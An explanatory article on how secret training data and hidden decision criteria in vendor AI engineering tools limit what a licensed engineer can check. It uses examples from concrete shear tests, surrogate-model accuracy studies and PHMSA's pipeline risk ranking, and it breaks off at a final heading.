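# Secret Training Data and Hidden Decision Criteria in AI Tools for Engineering Decisions

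## Who answers for the result and who holds the information

AI tools for engineering decisions use patterns in past examples to predict how a structure, machine or network will behave, or to propose what to build. Engineers use them to estimate strength, find defects, decide which assets to replace first and generate designs, and often buy them from vendors. The engineer who uses such a tool on a project answers for the result, but the vendor holds the examples the tool learned from and the rules it uses to turn a computation into advice, and may keep both secret.

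A hypothetical engineer in Florida is designing a roof in which a steel casting of unusual shape joins six members. The casting must carry 300 kilonewtons (kN). Testing one to destruction would take weeks, so the engineer enters the geometry into a vendor's program. Within a few seconds, a machine-learning model predicts that the casting will fail at 420 kN, and the program displays a green mark and the word "acceptable". The engineer must decide whether to put a professional seal on drawings that depend on that figure.

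Training data are the examples a model learned from, including the answers (labels) attached to them. For the casting, they are the shapes and steels of earlier castings and the load at which each one failed. Decision criteria are the objectives, weights, constraints, thresholds and rules that turn a model's computation into a recommendation. Here they include the margin over 300 kN at which the mark turns green, and the choice between reporting an average strength and a cautious one. That choice alone can change the recommendation. If 420 kN is an average, and real castings scatter around it in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 per cent, then one casting in twenty will fail below about 316 kN. Reporting this lower figure instead of the average cuts the margin over the required load from 40 per cent to about 5.

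An AI tool is opaque when its user cannot find out how it produced an output, either because the vendor keeps this secret or because the model is too complex to follow. An audit is a check of whether an output should be relied on for a stated use, carried out by someone who can reject it. The engineer with the casting can audit the output because they can reject it by withholding the seal.

### The kinds of tool

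The casting program is a surrogate model, a learned model that predicts the result of a slower simulation or physical test. Engineers use surrogates for their speed. Denise Ramsey, who chaired Florida's engineering board in 2025, listed faster modelling and testing first among the areas where AI affects engineering, because it lets engineers optimise a design earlier. Defect classifiers sort images or signals into sound and defective, and inspectors use them on radiographs of welds or drone photographs of concrete. An asset-failure ranking orders pipes, pumps or transformers by how likely each is to fail, so that a utility that can afford two hundred new mains can choose which pipes to replace. Zana Raybon, the executive director of the same Florida board, counts predictive maintenance and load calculations among the tasks that AI tools now perform.

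Generative design programs propose the design itself. Maket.ai, for example, produces several design options from a client's specifications. It appears in SGH's *Seven Questions on Artificial Intelligence and Its Use by AEC Design Professionals* (2024), a briefing by an engineer at the consultancy Simpson Gumpertz & Heger and a construction lawyer. Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, draft reports, summarise inspection records and search standards.

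These tools differ in how soon anyone can find out that they were wrong. An engineer can run the slow simulation behind a surrogate's prediction, and an inspector can cut open a suspect weld. A ranking of water mains can't be checked this early. The utility learns over ten or twenty years which pipes burst, and it never learns when the ones it dug up would have failed.

### What is new compared with conventional engineering software

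Engineers have relied for decades on programs whose source code they cannot read. The most familiar in structural work is the finite-element program, which divides a body into small elements, sets up the equations of equilibrium for each and solves them together. Commercial vendors seldom publish the code, but they normally supply a theory manual, with the equations, element types and material laws, and a set of verification problems whose answers the user can look up in a textbook.

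A cantilever beam is the simplest of these problems. Elementary beam theory gives a tip deflection of *PL*³/(3*EI*) for a load *P* at the free end of a beam of length *L*, with stiffness *E* and second moment of area *I*. The tip of a steel beam 3 metres long, with *E* = 200 gigapascals, *I* = 8 × 10⁻⁵ m⁴ and a load of 10 kN, should sink by about 5.6 millimetres. If the program returns 7 millimetres, either the program or the user has made a mistake, and the user knows to look for it.

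This is verification, which means checking that the program has done the calculation correctly. Validation means checking that the calculation matches reality for the intended use. The cantilever formula cannot show this, because a program may solve its equations correctly while the real beam has a crack in it or a support that gives way.

A learned model has nothing quite like the theory manual. The vendor can describe the model's general structure and training procedure, but its behaviour is determined by numerical weights, which depend on the training data. SGH describes the methods of conventional, tested commercial software as "prescriptive and defined/derived", whereas it considers AI results more like the responses of another person.

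Engineers have therefore long relied on closed-source software and on formulas fitted to data. Design codes, for example, contain empirical formulas for the shear strength of concrete beams, whose coefficients researchers adjusted to match laboratory tests. But such a formula has only a handful of coefficients, and other engineers can read it, criticize it and usually find the tests behind it. A vendor's learned model may have millions of coefficients, fitted to examples that nobody outside the company has seen. The method behind a closed-source finite-element program is public, so a second engineer can solve the same problem in a rival program and expect the results to agree. Two vendors' learned models may disagree about the casting even if neither contains a programming error, and no published theory will show which is right.

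Secret training data also makes a tool's limits harder to find. A model's domain of applicability is the range of conditions over which someone has shown it to be accurate. In linear elastic analysis, the assumptions give a good first idea of that range. The analysis assumes that deformations are small and stress is proportional to strain, so its results are wrong once the steel yields. A learned model's range depends on which examples the vendor collected and tested, so a vendor that keeps this data secret also hides the model's limits, unless it publishes them separately.

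Users of conventional programs with poor manuals are not much better placed than users of AI tools with secret training data. A surrogate model that its vendor trained on finite-element results is still based on a public method. AI tools differ most from older practice when their training labels record events, such as pipe bursts, or judgments, such as an inspector's opinion of a weld, because only the training data then show what a correct answer looks like.

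### Responsible charge

Responsible charge is the licensed engineer's duty to direct and control the engineering work that he or she seals. State licensing boards enforce it in the United States, and Florida has a rule specifically about software. *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993), rule 61G15-30.008, is one sentence that makes engineers "responsible for the results generated by any computer software" or hardware on which their services rely. It makes no exception for software that the engineer cannot inspect, and its text has not changed since January 1993.

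The engineer with the casting answers for the 420 kN. The vendor most likely does not, because software licences disclaim liability for the output, as SGH warns. Raybon also insists that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work. She asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced, but her only advice on this is to use the tools with care.

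California's rule shows more clearly what reviewing and approving would take. Under the California Code of Regulations (title 16, section 404.1), an engineer who signs documents must be capable of answering questions from other licensed engineers, likely on subjects such as design criteria and methods of analysis. The engineer need not defend a decision as in an adversarial setting, only show enough knowledge of the project to have made or approved that decision. Asked about the casting, the engineer could name the product and describe the inputs, but would depend on the vendor to explain what the green mark means and why a casting of this shape should fail at 420 kN.

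The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors goes further. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require a licensee who uses AI to oversee all data inputs and to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". These inputs are the data the licensee feeds into the tool, and the guidelines do not mention the data the vendor used to train it. Reproducing the output could make up for that gap where an independent calculation exists, as it does for many surrogate models. Read literally, though, the requirement seems to exclude most large failure rankings, because an engineer without a ranking model cannot put ten thousand pipes in the same order.

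The licensing text that comes closest to addressing training data is a position statement adopted in 2025 by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of the state boards. Under it, AI results should be verifiable, "with clear documentation of methodologies, data sources, and assumptions". The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), and told them that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule and that more guidance might follow. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors declined a request for an opinion on AI software, saying its existing rules were adequate. That is a reasonable view of who is responsible, which AI does not change, but it does not help an engineer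 who wants to document a data source that the vendor will not name.

### NSPE Case 24-2

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional body, applies the society's code of ethics to cases with unnamed parties. Its opinions are not legal advice, according to NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* page, but they are the fullest reasoning available on how responsible charge applies to AI. In Case 24-2, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a client wanted an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", to prepare a report on an emerging groundwater contaminant, along with plans and specifications for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had just retired. Engineer A used AI software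 to write the first draft of the report and an AI drafting tool, new to both the market and Engineer A, to produce the preliminary design.

Engineer A checked the report's key facts against journal articles, ran searches to make sure the wording did not copy existing text, and then sealed the draft. Engineer A gave the design documents only a cursory review and made a few adjustments for site conditions. The client thought the report was satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The client found that the design documents had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

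The Board called the use of AI for the report partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, so it remained under Engineer A's direction and control. But Engineer A had uploaded the client's information without permission, which the Board considered tantamount to placing it in the public domain, and had left out technical citations. On the design documents the Board found that using an AI drafting tool was not unethical in itself. What was unethical was sealing the result without having maintained responsible charge over the tool and its output. Engineer A had no professional duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, the Board concluded, although it encouraged disclosure where AI plays a significant role. (Its discussion leans further towards disclosure than that, treating AI as a contributor to whom the engineer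 owes credit.)

To explain what supervision would have looked like, the Board compared the AI tool with an engineering intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints for the solution, then considers and challenges the recommendations, and accepts the work only after understanding it. The comparison works well for a drawing or a report but less well for the casting, because a supervisor can ask an intern for the calculation sheets and the textbook behind a figure of 420 kN, and can find out whether the intern has seen such a casting before. SGH also recommends checking AI output as one would check a colleague's, but concedes that the checker is at a disadvantage because AI responses lack the verbal and non-verbal cues that help in judging a person's answer.

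The case applies only so far, for two reasons. According to the stated facts, both tools were open-source, so the Board never had to consider a vendor's secrets. The errors in the plans were also ones that a diligent reader could find, as the client did. Even a diligent reader could not tell a wrong strength prediction from a right one just by reading it.

The definition of responsible charge that the Board used raises a further difficulty. It comes from an NSPE position statement, which requires active engagement "from conception to completion" and under which reviewing documents after preparation, without involvement in their development, is not enough. Customers take no part in developing a vendor's model. The definition probably does not forbid buying one, since the Board had accepted computer-aided drafting in a 1990 opinion (Case 90-6) and saw no ethical fault in AI drafting tools as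 such. More plausibly, it means that the engineer must control the decision to rely on the model's number. The engineer needs information to justify that decision, and the vendor holds some of it.

### What professional bodies ask for

A document by a working group that Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, set up in 2025 is more systematic about how much checking a given use requires. Cortis, Edman and colleagues, in *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, start from the position that sign-off is personal, that the engineer cannot delegate it to a tool, and that using AI transfers no liability. They then scale the controls to the possible harm:

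| Risk tier | Typical uses | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Formatting, clearer wording, summaries of non-critical information | Basic review for accuracy and appropriateness |
| Medium | Technical summaries, preliminary analysis, organising project information | Review by a competent engineer, with cross-checks against known data, calculations or standards |
| High | Anything that influences design decisions, safety-critical elements, regulatory compliance or formal sign-off | Formal verification and validation, traceability to source data and assumptions, independent review |

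The casting falls in the high tier, as do most of the tools described above when engineers use them for their main purpose. Secrecy limits traceability, because an engineer can trace the 420 kN back to the geometry file and the grade of steel but not to the castings the model learned from. Cortis and colleagues place their controls on engineers and their employers, and set no corresponding duty for the vendor.

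Others would involve the vendor directly. In a position statement on AI, NSPE holds that people who design or develop AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. It also supports transparency in algorithms and data so that users can understand how a system reaches its decisions. Jeff Albee, a vice president at the engineering firm Stantec, has argued for industry-specific rules and would ask, among other things, how much training data there was and how good it was. These are proposals, and the profession is still forming its view. NSPE's AI Workgroup is gathering opinions from engineering firms, insurers, lawyers and academics on the gaps in current practice, and is holding a web event called *AI and the Licensed Engineer* on 14 October 2026.

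### Three sources of opacity

How much such disclosure would achieve depends on why the engineer cannot see how the tool works. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, where the information is available but the reader lacks the training to understand it. The third comes from the complexity of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they work, which make them opaque even to experts.

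Even if the vendor of the casting program disclosed the code, the weights, all the training examples and the rule for the green mark, an engineer who had never studied statistics could not judge most of the material without training or a specialist's help. The specialist would find that the figure of 420 kN came from perhaps several million multiplications, in which no single weight represents the thickness of a wall or the radius of a corner. Disclosure removes secrecy but not the other two obstacles, the engineer's lack of training and the difficulty of interpreting the calculation. Secrecy makes both worse, because neither training nor a specialist is of much use when there is nothing to examine.

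Disclosure is useful even if nobody can follow the model. The threshold behind a green mark may fit on one line, and an engineer can compare the cases in the training data with the job in hand without understanding how the model works. If the thickest casting in the vendor's data had walls of 40 millimetres and the roof needs 70, the engineer can tell that the prediction lies outside the range of the training data.

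## What an engineer cannot check when the training data are secret

The engineer in Florida cannot tell whether the 420 kN is an extrapolation unless the vendor gives the range of its castings. Secrecy can also hide other faults. The labels may come from a simulation or a code formula instead of a test. The data may leave out the failures that matter most, or describe materials and standards that have since changed. The vendor may have measured accuracy on cases that were also in the training data. The shear strength of concrete beams is useful for illustrating most of these faults, because researchers have published hundreds of tests and anyone can compare a prediction with the data behind it.

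### Concrete beams without stirrups

Shear is the force that tends to slide one part of a beam past the next. Stirrups are steel bars that cross the depth of the beam and hold it together when a diagonal crack opens. Designers traditionally leave them out of thick foundation slabs to speed up construction, so the concrete must resist the shear largely on its own.

Engineers estimate this resistance as a shear stress multiplied by the width and depth of the beam. For more than half a century, the building code of the American Concrete Institute (ACI) had a formula under which beams of the same proportions fail at the same stress, whatever their size. Real beams fail at a lower stress as they get deeper, which engineers call the size effect. Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020), in *Shear behaviour of thick slabs*, explain it by the width of the cracks. Cracks at mid-depth are further apart in a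 deep beam, so each one opens wider for the same stretch in the steel. Shear crosses a crack where stones in the concrete project from one face and bear against the other, and they lose their grip as the crack widens. The greatest stress that a crack can transmit, in megapascals (MPa), is

*v* = 0.18√*f* / (0.31 + 24*w*/(*a* + 16))

where *f* is the compressive strength of the concrete in MPa, *w* the crack width and *a* the size of the largest stones, both in millimetres. In concrete of 43.2 MPa with 14-millimetre stones, a crack 1 millimetre wide can transmit about 1.07 MPa, and a crack 3.33 millimetres wide only 0.40.

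The old formula, which ACI adopted in 1963, missed this because the many beams tested to support it had an average effective depth of only 340 millimetres, measured from the compressed face to the centre of the steel. Later collections of tests also contain few deep beams. Yu, Le and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Main Models for Size Effect on Shear Strength*, analysed 784 tests on beams without stirrups and found that 87 per cent were less than 508 millimetres deep and 97 per cent less than 1.27 metres. Some structures have much deeper members, such as the 5.4-metre-thick foundation slab of the Wilshire Grand Center, a tower in Los Angeles.

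To find out what happens at such depths, Collins and his colleagues at the University of Toronto built a strip of slab 4 metres deep and 250 millimetres wide, with 19 metres between supports. They left the stirrups out of the longer part. Before loading the strip, they held a contest to predict its failure load and received 66 entries from academics and practising engineers. Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues report in *Prediction of Shear Failure of Large Beam Based on Fracture Mechanics* that the entries ran from 250 to 3,773 kN. The strip failed at 685 kN, and half the entries were between 1.5 and 5.5 times that load.

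The 2014 edition of the ACI code gave 2,615 kN, almost four times the real strength. The Canadian concrete code and the American highway bridge code, which both allow for the size effect, gave 675 kN. Cervenka and colleagues won the contest with 745 kN, calculated with a finite-element model of the cracking. ACI added a size effect to its 2019 edition, which gives 394 kN, a safe but very cautious figure.

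The strip was the deepest in a series of Toronto tests, and the other beams show where the 2014 formula began to fail. These had no stirrups and were of ordinary-strength concrete:

| Effective depth (mm) | Measured strength ÷ strength under the 2014 ACI code |
|---|---|
| 110 | 1.20 |
| 450 | 0.97 |
| 925 | 0.68 |
| 1,400 (two beams) | 0.61 and 0.55 |
| 1,890 | 0.47 |
| 3,840 | 0.38 |

(The last ratio is less extreme than 685 against 2,615 mainly because the forces in the table include the beam's own weight.) The formula was accurate for beams up to about half a metre deep, which include most of the world's test beams, and an engineer who checked it in that range would have had no reason to doubt it.

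A learned model can fail in the same way. *Predicting shear strength of slender beams without reinforcement* (Nguyen, Ly and Tran, 2022) describes machine-learning models trained on 1,118 published test results. An engineer designing a slab 4 metres deep can look up tests of this kind and see that hardly any of the beams come near that depth. For example, Karl-Heinz Reineck and Birol Fitik compiled 946 selected tests in a 2022 report for DAfStb, the German committee for structural concrete, and anyone can buy the report for about €190. If a vendor sold a similar model without naming its data, the engineer could enter a depth of 4,000 mm but could not check whether the model had been trained on beams near that depth.

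The engineer would need to know more than the greatest depth in the data. Yu and colleagues found that the deep test beams also differed from the shallow ones in other ways. The average proportion of steel fell by a factor of about ten from the smallest sizes to the largest, so a model's estimate of the effect of depth may include some of the effect of steel, or the reverse. A plain regression on all the tests shows failure stress falling roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of depth. When Yu and colleagues removed beams until the other properties were nearly even across sizes, the results agreed with a formula in which failure stress eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square root of depth. If each rule held over a tenfold increase in depth, the failure stress would drop to 46 per cent of its original value under the cube-root rule and 32 per cent under the square-root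 rule.

Theory does not settle the matter either. Yu and colleagues attribute the size effect to the energy that a large beam releases as it cracks, and they reject the explanation based on crack widths. They calculate that the stress across the diagonal crack supplies about 40 per cent of the concrete's resistance in small beams but only 23 per cent in one 1.89 metres deep. The Toronto strip's result was within 2 per cent of the predictions of the codes that Yu's group criticises on theoretical grounds. This is good evidence for those codes at 4 metres, but it is only one test. Because specialists disagree about how to extrapolate, an engineer has more reason to ask whether a model is doing so.

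### How an average hides the deep beams

Vendors tend to summarise accuracy in one figure, and this figure depends on the mixture of cases in the test. In an illustrative example, 95 per cent of the test cases are shallow beams, for which the model's average error is 8 per cent, and 5 per cent are deep beams, for which it is 30 per cent. The headline error is then

0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 30 = 9.1 per cent.

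An engineer with a deep slab should expect an error of 30 per cent, not the reported overall error of 9.1 per cent. Even if the error on the deep beams were 50 per cent, the overall error would rise only to 10.1 per cent.

The Toronto series contains a real case of this. Across all twenty beams, including some with stirrups, measured strength averaged 0.82 of the 2014 code's prediction, which seems a modest shortfall, but the deepest beam without stirrups reached only 0.38. Breaking down the error by depth would expose the problem, if the breakdown included the number of cases in each band. If the vendor's test had 200 beams, the figure for deep beams in the example would depend on only ten. The breakdown should also separate overestimates from underestimates, because only overestimates are dangerous in a strength calculation.

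### Measuring the distance to the training data

An engineer who has the training data can measure how unfamiliar a new design is. The simplest way is to find its nearest neighbour, the training case most like it. The engineer divides each property by its typical spread, so that depth in millimetres and steel in per cent count on the same scale, and then computes

*D* = minᵢ √( Σⱼ ((*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢⱼ)/*s*ⱼ)² )

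where *x*ⱼ is property *j* of the new design, *x*ᵢⱼ the same property of training case *i*, and *s*ⱼ the standard deviation of that property in the training data. If *D* is large, no training case resembles the design. Averaging over several neighbours makes the result depend less on one stray case. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026), which concerns airflow around wing sections, uses the mean distance to five. Its tests include a sequence of shapes that runs from a standard wing section to an ellipse a quarter as thick as it is long, and the ellipse lies beyond the 99th percentile of the distances in the benchmark.

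The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a design lies from the centre of the data and allows for properties that vary together. Its square is

*D*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

where **x** lists the properties of the new design, **μ** holds their averages in the training data and **Σ** their variances and covariances. Suppose, for illustration, that depth and steel content have a correlation of −0.8, because deep test beams tend to have little steel. A beam 1.5 standard deviations deeper than average, with steel 1.5 standard deviations below average, lies at a distance of about 1.6. An equally deep beam with steel 1.5 standard deviations above average lies at 4.7. A check of each property's range would probably pass both, although the data contain few beams like the second.

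In both formulas the user knows only **x**. The nearest-neighbour check needs every training case, or a vendor willing to run it inside the program and display the result. The Mahalanobis distance needs only a summary, which for six properties consists of six averages and 21 variances and covariances. A competitor could not reconstruct the individual tests from those 27 numbers. However, the summary does not show gaps in the data. If the data contained shallow beams and very deep ones with nothing between, a beam of medium depth would lie close to the centre but far from every real case.

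Users cannot recover the missing facts by questioning the model. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish levels of disclosure, from short descriptions to full access. They consider even a short description of a generative model's data extremely hard to verify from the trained model alone.

Developers do not agree on which designs count as unfamiliar. *DoMINO* (2025), which presents a surrogate for large engineering simulations, classes a test car as outside the training distribution if its drag force is below the minimum or above the maximum in the training set. To apply this test, an engineer would need those two values, which the vendor holds, and would already need to know the car's drag. The test would also fail to flag a car with an unusual shape but ordinary drag.

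A tool's estimate of its own uncertainty is not a reliable substitute for the distance check. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a study from the chip-maker NVIDIA, compared three ways of estimating uncertainty and warn that an unfamiliar input does not necessarily produce a high uncertainty. Two of the methods measure the spread between several predictions, which come from separately trained models or from random variations of one model. Neither compares the new design with the training data, and the spread will be small if all the predictions share the same mistake. The third method measures distance using features that the model has learned, so it gives no warning if the model represents a strange design by features that it also uses for familiar ones.

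### Where the labels came from

A model learns to reproduce its labels, whatever their source. A vendor who wanted to cover deep beams would find almost no laboratory tests of them, and might instead calculate the strength of ten thousand imaginary beams with the 2014 ACI formula. The model would then learn to predict that the Toronto strip carries about 2,615 kN. It might also do very well on held-out cases, which are kept out of training, because the same formula would have supplied their answers. A high score would verify that the model copies the formula without validating the model against real beams.

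Labels from a good simulation are better, but they still depend on the analyst's settings. After the contest, Cervenka and colleagues repeated their winning analysis with different meshes, the grids of small elements into which the program divides the beam. With the simpler of two element types, the predicted strength ranged from 646 to 906 kN as the element size varied between 50 and 400 millimetres. They then ran 32 simulations in which the concrete's tensile strength and resistance to cracking varied randomly from place to place. The predicted strengths ranged from 544 to 907 kN and averaged 690 kN, very close to the test result. A vendor's simulated labels would reflect one such set of choices, so the engineer needs to know the solver, the mesh and the material model, and how the simulations compared with physical tests.

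Some training labels come from people, and may reflect the judgment of only a few. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, warns engineers using the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. The doctors who trained it found real patient records incomplete and hard to use, so they turned increasingly to hypothetical patients. As a result, the program learned largely from the recommendations of a handful of doctors at one hospital, and users elsewhere complained that it ignored local practice. A weld classifier could have the same fault if three inspectors at one fabricator had labelled all its radiographs. The engineer would learn this from a statement of who or what assigned the labels and what share came from each source.

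### Failures that never reached the data

Models that predict failure need examples of it, and ordinary record-keeping loses many of them. Suppose a water utility laid a hundred mains in 1950 and began keeping digital records in 2000. By then sixty had burst, and the utility had replaced them. Four more burst over the next twenty years. The digital records therefore cover only forty of the original mains, of which 36 reached the age of seventy. A model trained on those records would estimate that 90 per cent of such pipes last that long, when the true figure is 36 per cent.

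The engineer could discover the error by checking when recording began and whether the data include pipes the utility had already removed. The number of failures also matters because a data set of ten thousand pipes with thirty bursts contains much less information about bursting than its size suggests.

Laboratory records can also lack failures, because a technician may load a casting to the force the customer specified, find it intact and stop. Its strength is then known only to exceed that force. A vendor who discards such tests removes the strongest castings from the data, and one who enters the final load as the strength understates their strength. Both practices make predictions too low, which is safe but wasteful. Compilers of public databases can explain such choices. Reineck and Fitik, for example, detail the criteria they used to select their beams.

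### Old materials and old standards

Even a complete set of test data can become outdated as stronger concretes come into use. In the Toronto series, two beams 1.4 metres deep, with concrete strengths of 38 and 40 MPa, failed at shear forces of 265 and 243 kN. Another, with concrete of almost 74 MPa, failed at 240 kN. It should have carried over a third more than the others under the common assumption that shear strength rises with the square root of concrete strength. A model trained only on older, weaker concretes would have no example to correct that assumption. An engineer could see this risk from the range of concrete strengths if the training data were disclosed.

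Whether a design is labeled acceptable depends on the standard in force at the time. The 2014 ACI code gives the Toronto strip a strength of 2,615 kN, while the 2019 code gives 394 kN, less than a sixth as much. A tool trained on designs approved before the change would reproduce decisions that violate the current code, and an engineer would need to know which edition the labels were based on to recognize this. Hoke describes the same problem with Watson, where treatment guidelines changed so fast that even complete patient records were of doubtful value for training.

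### Test cases that leaked into training

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases reaches the model during training, so that the test score partly measures memorization. Duplicate data can cause it. Beam databases draw on the same published experiments, so a vendor who trained a model on one database and tested it on another would probably test it on many of the beams it was trained on.

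Near-duplicates are harder to notice. Three of the Toronto beams were about 440 millimetres deep, with similar concrete and steel. They differed mainly in width and failed at almost the same stress, between 0.99 and 1.08 MPa. If a vendor splits the data at random, two of these beams may end up in the training set and one in the test set, and the model can predict the third correctly without having learned much about shear. Holding out a whole laboratory's beams, or all beams above a certain depth, gives a harder and less misleading test. An engineer could judge the vendor's score if the vendor disclosed which cases were in each set, or at least its rule for dividing them.

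Leakage can also occur when developers choose between versions of a model. Tangsali and colleagues had 150 simulated car crashes and trained on 135. They used eight of the others to choose among versions of the model saved during training, and counted only the remaining seven as held out. A vendor who reported accuracy on those eight could overstate it, because the chosen version may have done best on them partly by chance.

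In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. In their own case study, on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed far better than older statistical ones, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. Outsiders could find these mistakes because they had access to enough of the papers' data and code. A customer who receives only a percentage from a vendor cannot make the same checks.

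### How accurate surrogates are on unfamiliar designs

Unfair comparisons have also led to overstated results. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim found that, of 76 papers claiming that a learned solver for fluid flow beat a conventional one, 60 had used a weak comparison, such as a slow method or one run at needlessly high accuracy. Such comparisons inflate claims about speed, and access to the training data would not reveal them. The engineer would need to know which conventional solver the vendor had used and how.

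More recent studies test surrogates directly on designs unlike those in training. Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSHIFT*, built four sets of industrial simulations and trained models on one part of each range of conditions. They then tested the models on another part. The errors below are normalised, with zero for a perfect prediction, and come from tests of medium difficulty:

| Task | Model | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
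|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling of steel | GraphSAGE | 0.020 | 0.199 |
| Hot rolling of steel | Transolver | 0.023 | 0.679 |
| Sheet metal forming | Transolver | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| Electric motor rotor | Transolver | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Heat sink | Transolver | 0.181 | 0.400 |

These figures are favourable because Setinek and colleagues had already adapted the models using inputs, though not answers, from the new range. In hot rolling, the two models had similar held-out scores on familiar conditions, so an engineer comparing those scores would have had little reason to prefer either. Outside the training range, one model's error was more than three times the other's. Yet on the rotor, the worse model lost no accuracy outside its training range. Leaving that range is therefore a reason to check a prediction, but it does not prove the prediction wrong. Setinek and colleagues also caution that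 the size of the change in input values can be a misleading guide to the difficulty.

Tangsali and colleagues found a similar pattern in car aerodynamics. They trained surrogates only on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, but also tested them on other shapes. The basic model's average error in drag was 4.4 per cent on new fastbacks and 4.0 per cent on notchbacks, which have a separate boot, but 9.7 per cent on estates, which have long roofs. A variant that averages several randomised predictions was less accurate on fastbacks, with an error of 6.0 per cent, but more accurate on estates, at 6.3 per cent. A buyer who chose by accuracy on fastbacks would have picked the less accurate tool for estates.

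*Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) reports the largest loss of accuracy, for a surrogate tested on 15 variants of a sedan outside the car families in its training data. The average drag error was 14.88 per cent. The coefficient of determination, *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average of the test cases, was −18.42. The squared errors were thus about 19 times as large as if the model had predicted the variants' average drag every time. Such a tool does not help an engineer choose between similar shapes, even if an error of 15 per cent sounds tolerable for a rough estimate.

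In that study the developers could repair the model because their system had flagged the sedan as unfamiliar. They simulated 150 variants of it and trained the model further on 120 of them. They then optimised the shape, and the surrogate's prediction for the final design was within 2.3 per cent of a full simulation. A customer who did not know which cars were in the training data would have had no particular reason to ask for those simulations.

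## What an engineer cannot check when the decision criteria are hidden

Even if the vendor disclosed every test in its training data, the engineer in Florida would not know why the mark beside 420 kN is green. The model only predicts a strength. The vendor's staff decided how much strength is enough for a green mark and what the program does when the user leaves a field blank. These are engineering judgments. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) counts turning a design's intent into parameters and interpreting code clauses among the steps that depend most on professional judgment. A vendor who builds such steps into a program makes the judgment once for all its customers, without seeing their projects.

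### A ranking with published criteria

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the American pipeline regulator, ranks pipelines to decide which to inspect first. It uses a scoring formula, not a learned model, but the formula contains most of the choices that a vendor's ranking tool would. PHMSA's *Risk Ranking Index Model (RRIM) Documentation* (2025) lists these choices.

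A tool's objective function is the quantity that it sorts by or tries to make as large or small as possible. PHMSA sorts by risk. For each stretch of pipeline, which it calls a unit, it adds up nine threat weights and multiplies the sum by a consequence factor:

risk score = (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*₉) × consequence factor

The weights determine how much each consideration counts. A unit that carries crude oil gets 6 points and one that carries carbon dioxide gets 1, while steel pipe with no outer coating adds at most 0.2. An engineer who thinks corrosion should count for more can object, because the figures are public.

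Some of the weights depend on value judgments as well as physics. In the consequence factor, a mile of crude-oil pipe more than 20 inches wide counts 225 in a populated area and 900 in an area that supplies drinking water. For highly volatile liquids, the figures are 1,350 and 18. Much of the contrast comes from how the substances behave when they escape, but PHMSA also multiplies by 9 for population and by 6 for drinking water, a ratio that no experiment could establish. Data can help set other weights. *Data-Driven Risk Models Could Help Target Pipeline Safety Inspections* (Kowalewski and Young) found that weights estimated statistically from safety data did better than weights set by expert judgment.

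PHMSA then groups units into inspection systems and sorts the systems into tiers. The highest-scoring quarter must be inspected at least every three years, the middle half every five and the lowest quarter every seven. A quarter of the systems will therefore always count as high-risk, even if every pipeline in the country becomes safer. A user cannot tell from the colour whether a vendor's red label is a relative ranking like this one or means that the probability of failure exceeds some fixed level.

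A one-line rule can reverse a ranking. Until 2019, PHMSA scored a system by averaging its units' scores, so a system with a single unit scoring 40 would have ranked above one with six units scoring 30 each. PHMSA now adds the scores and divides by four, which gives the single-unit system 10 and the six-unit system 45.

Default values fill gaps in the data. If PHMSA does not know what a liquid pipeline carries, it assumes refined products, which have the highest commodity weight, so the missing information raises the score. Fallback rules apply when the normal procedure cannot be used. If PHMSA finds no past inspection of a system, it treats the last one as eight years old, which makes the system overdue in every tier. A vendor could instead fill both gaps with averages. The pipelines with the most missing data would then look ordinary, and a user who saw only the final ranking would not know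 that it relied on guesses.

PHMSA did not always have such records. The US Government Accountability Office's *Pipeline Safety* (2017) found that officials had built the model on professional judgment without documenting how they chose the threat factors, weights or tier thresholds. PHMSA revised most of the weights the following year and tested them against past incidents. According to PHMSA's *Pipeline Risk Modeling* (2020), both the agency and the National Transportation Safety Board had also found general weaknesses in the models that pipeline companies use.

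### Hidden weights in a design program

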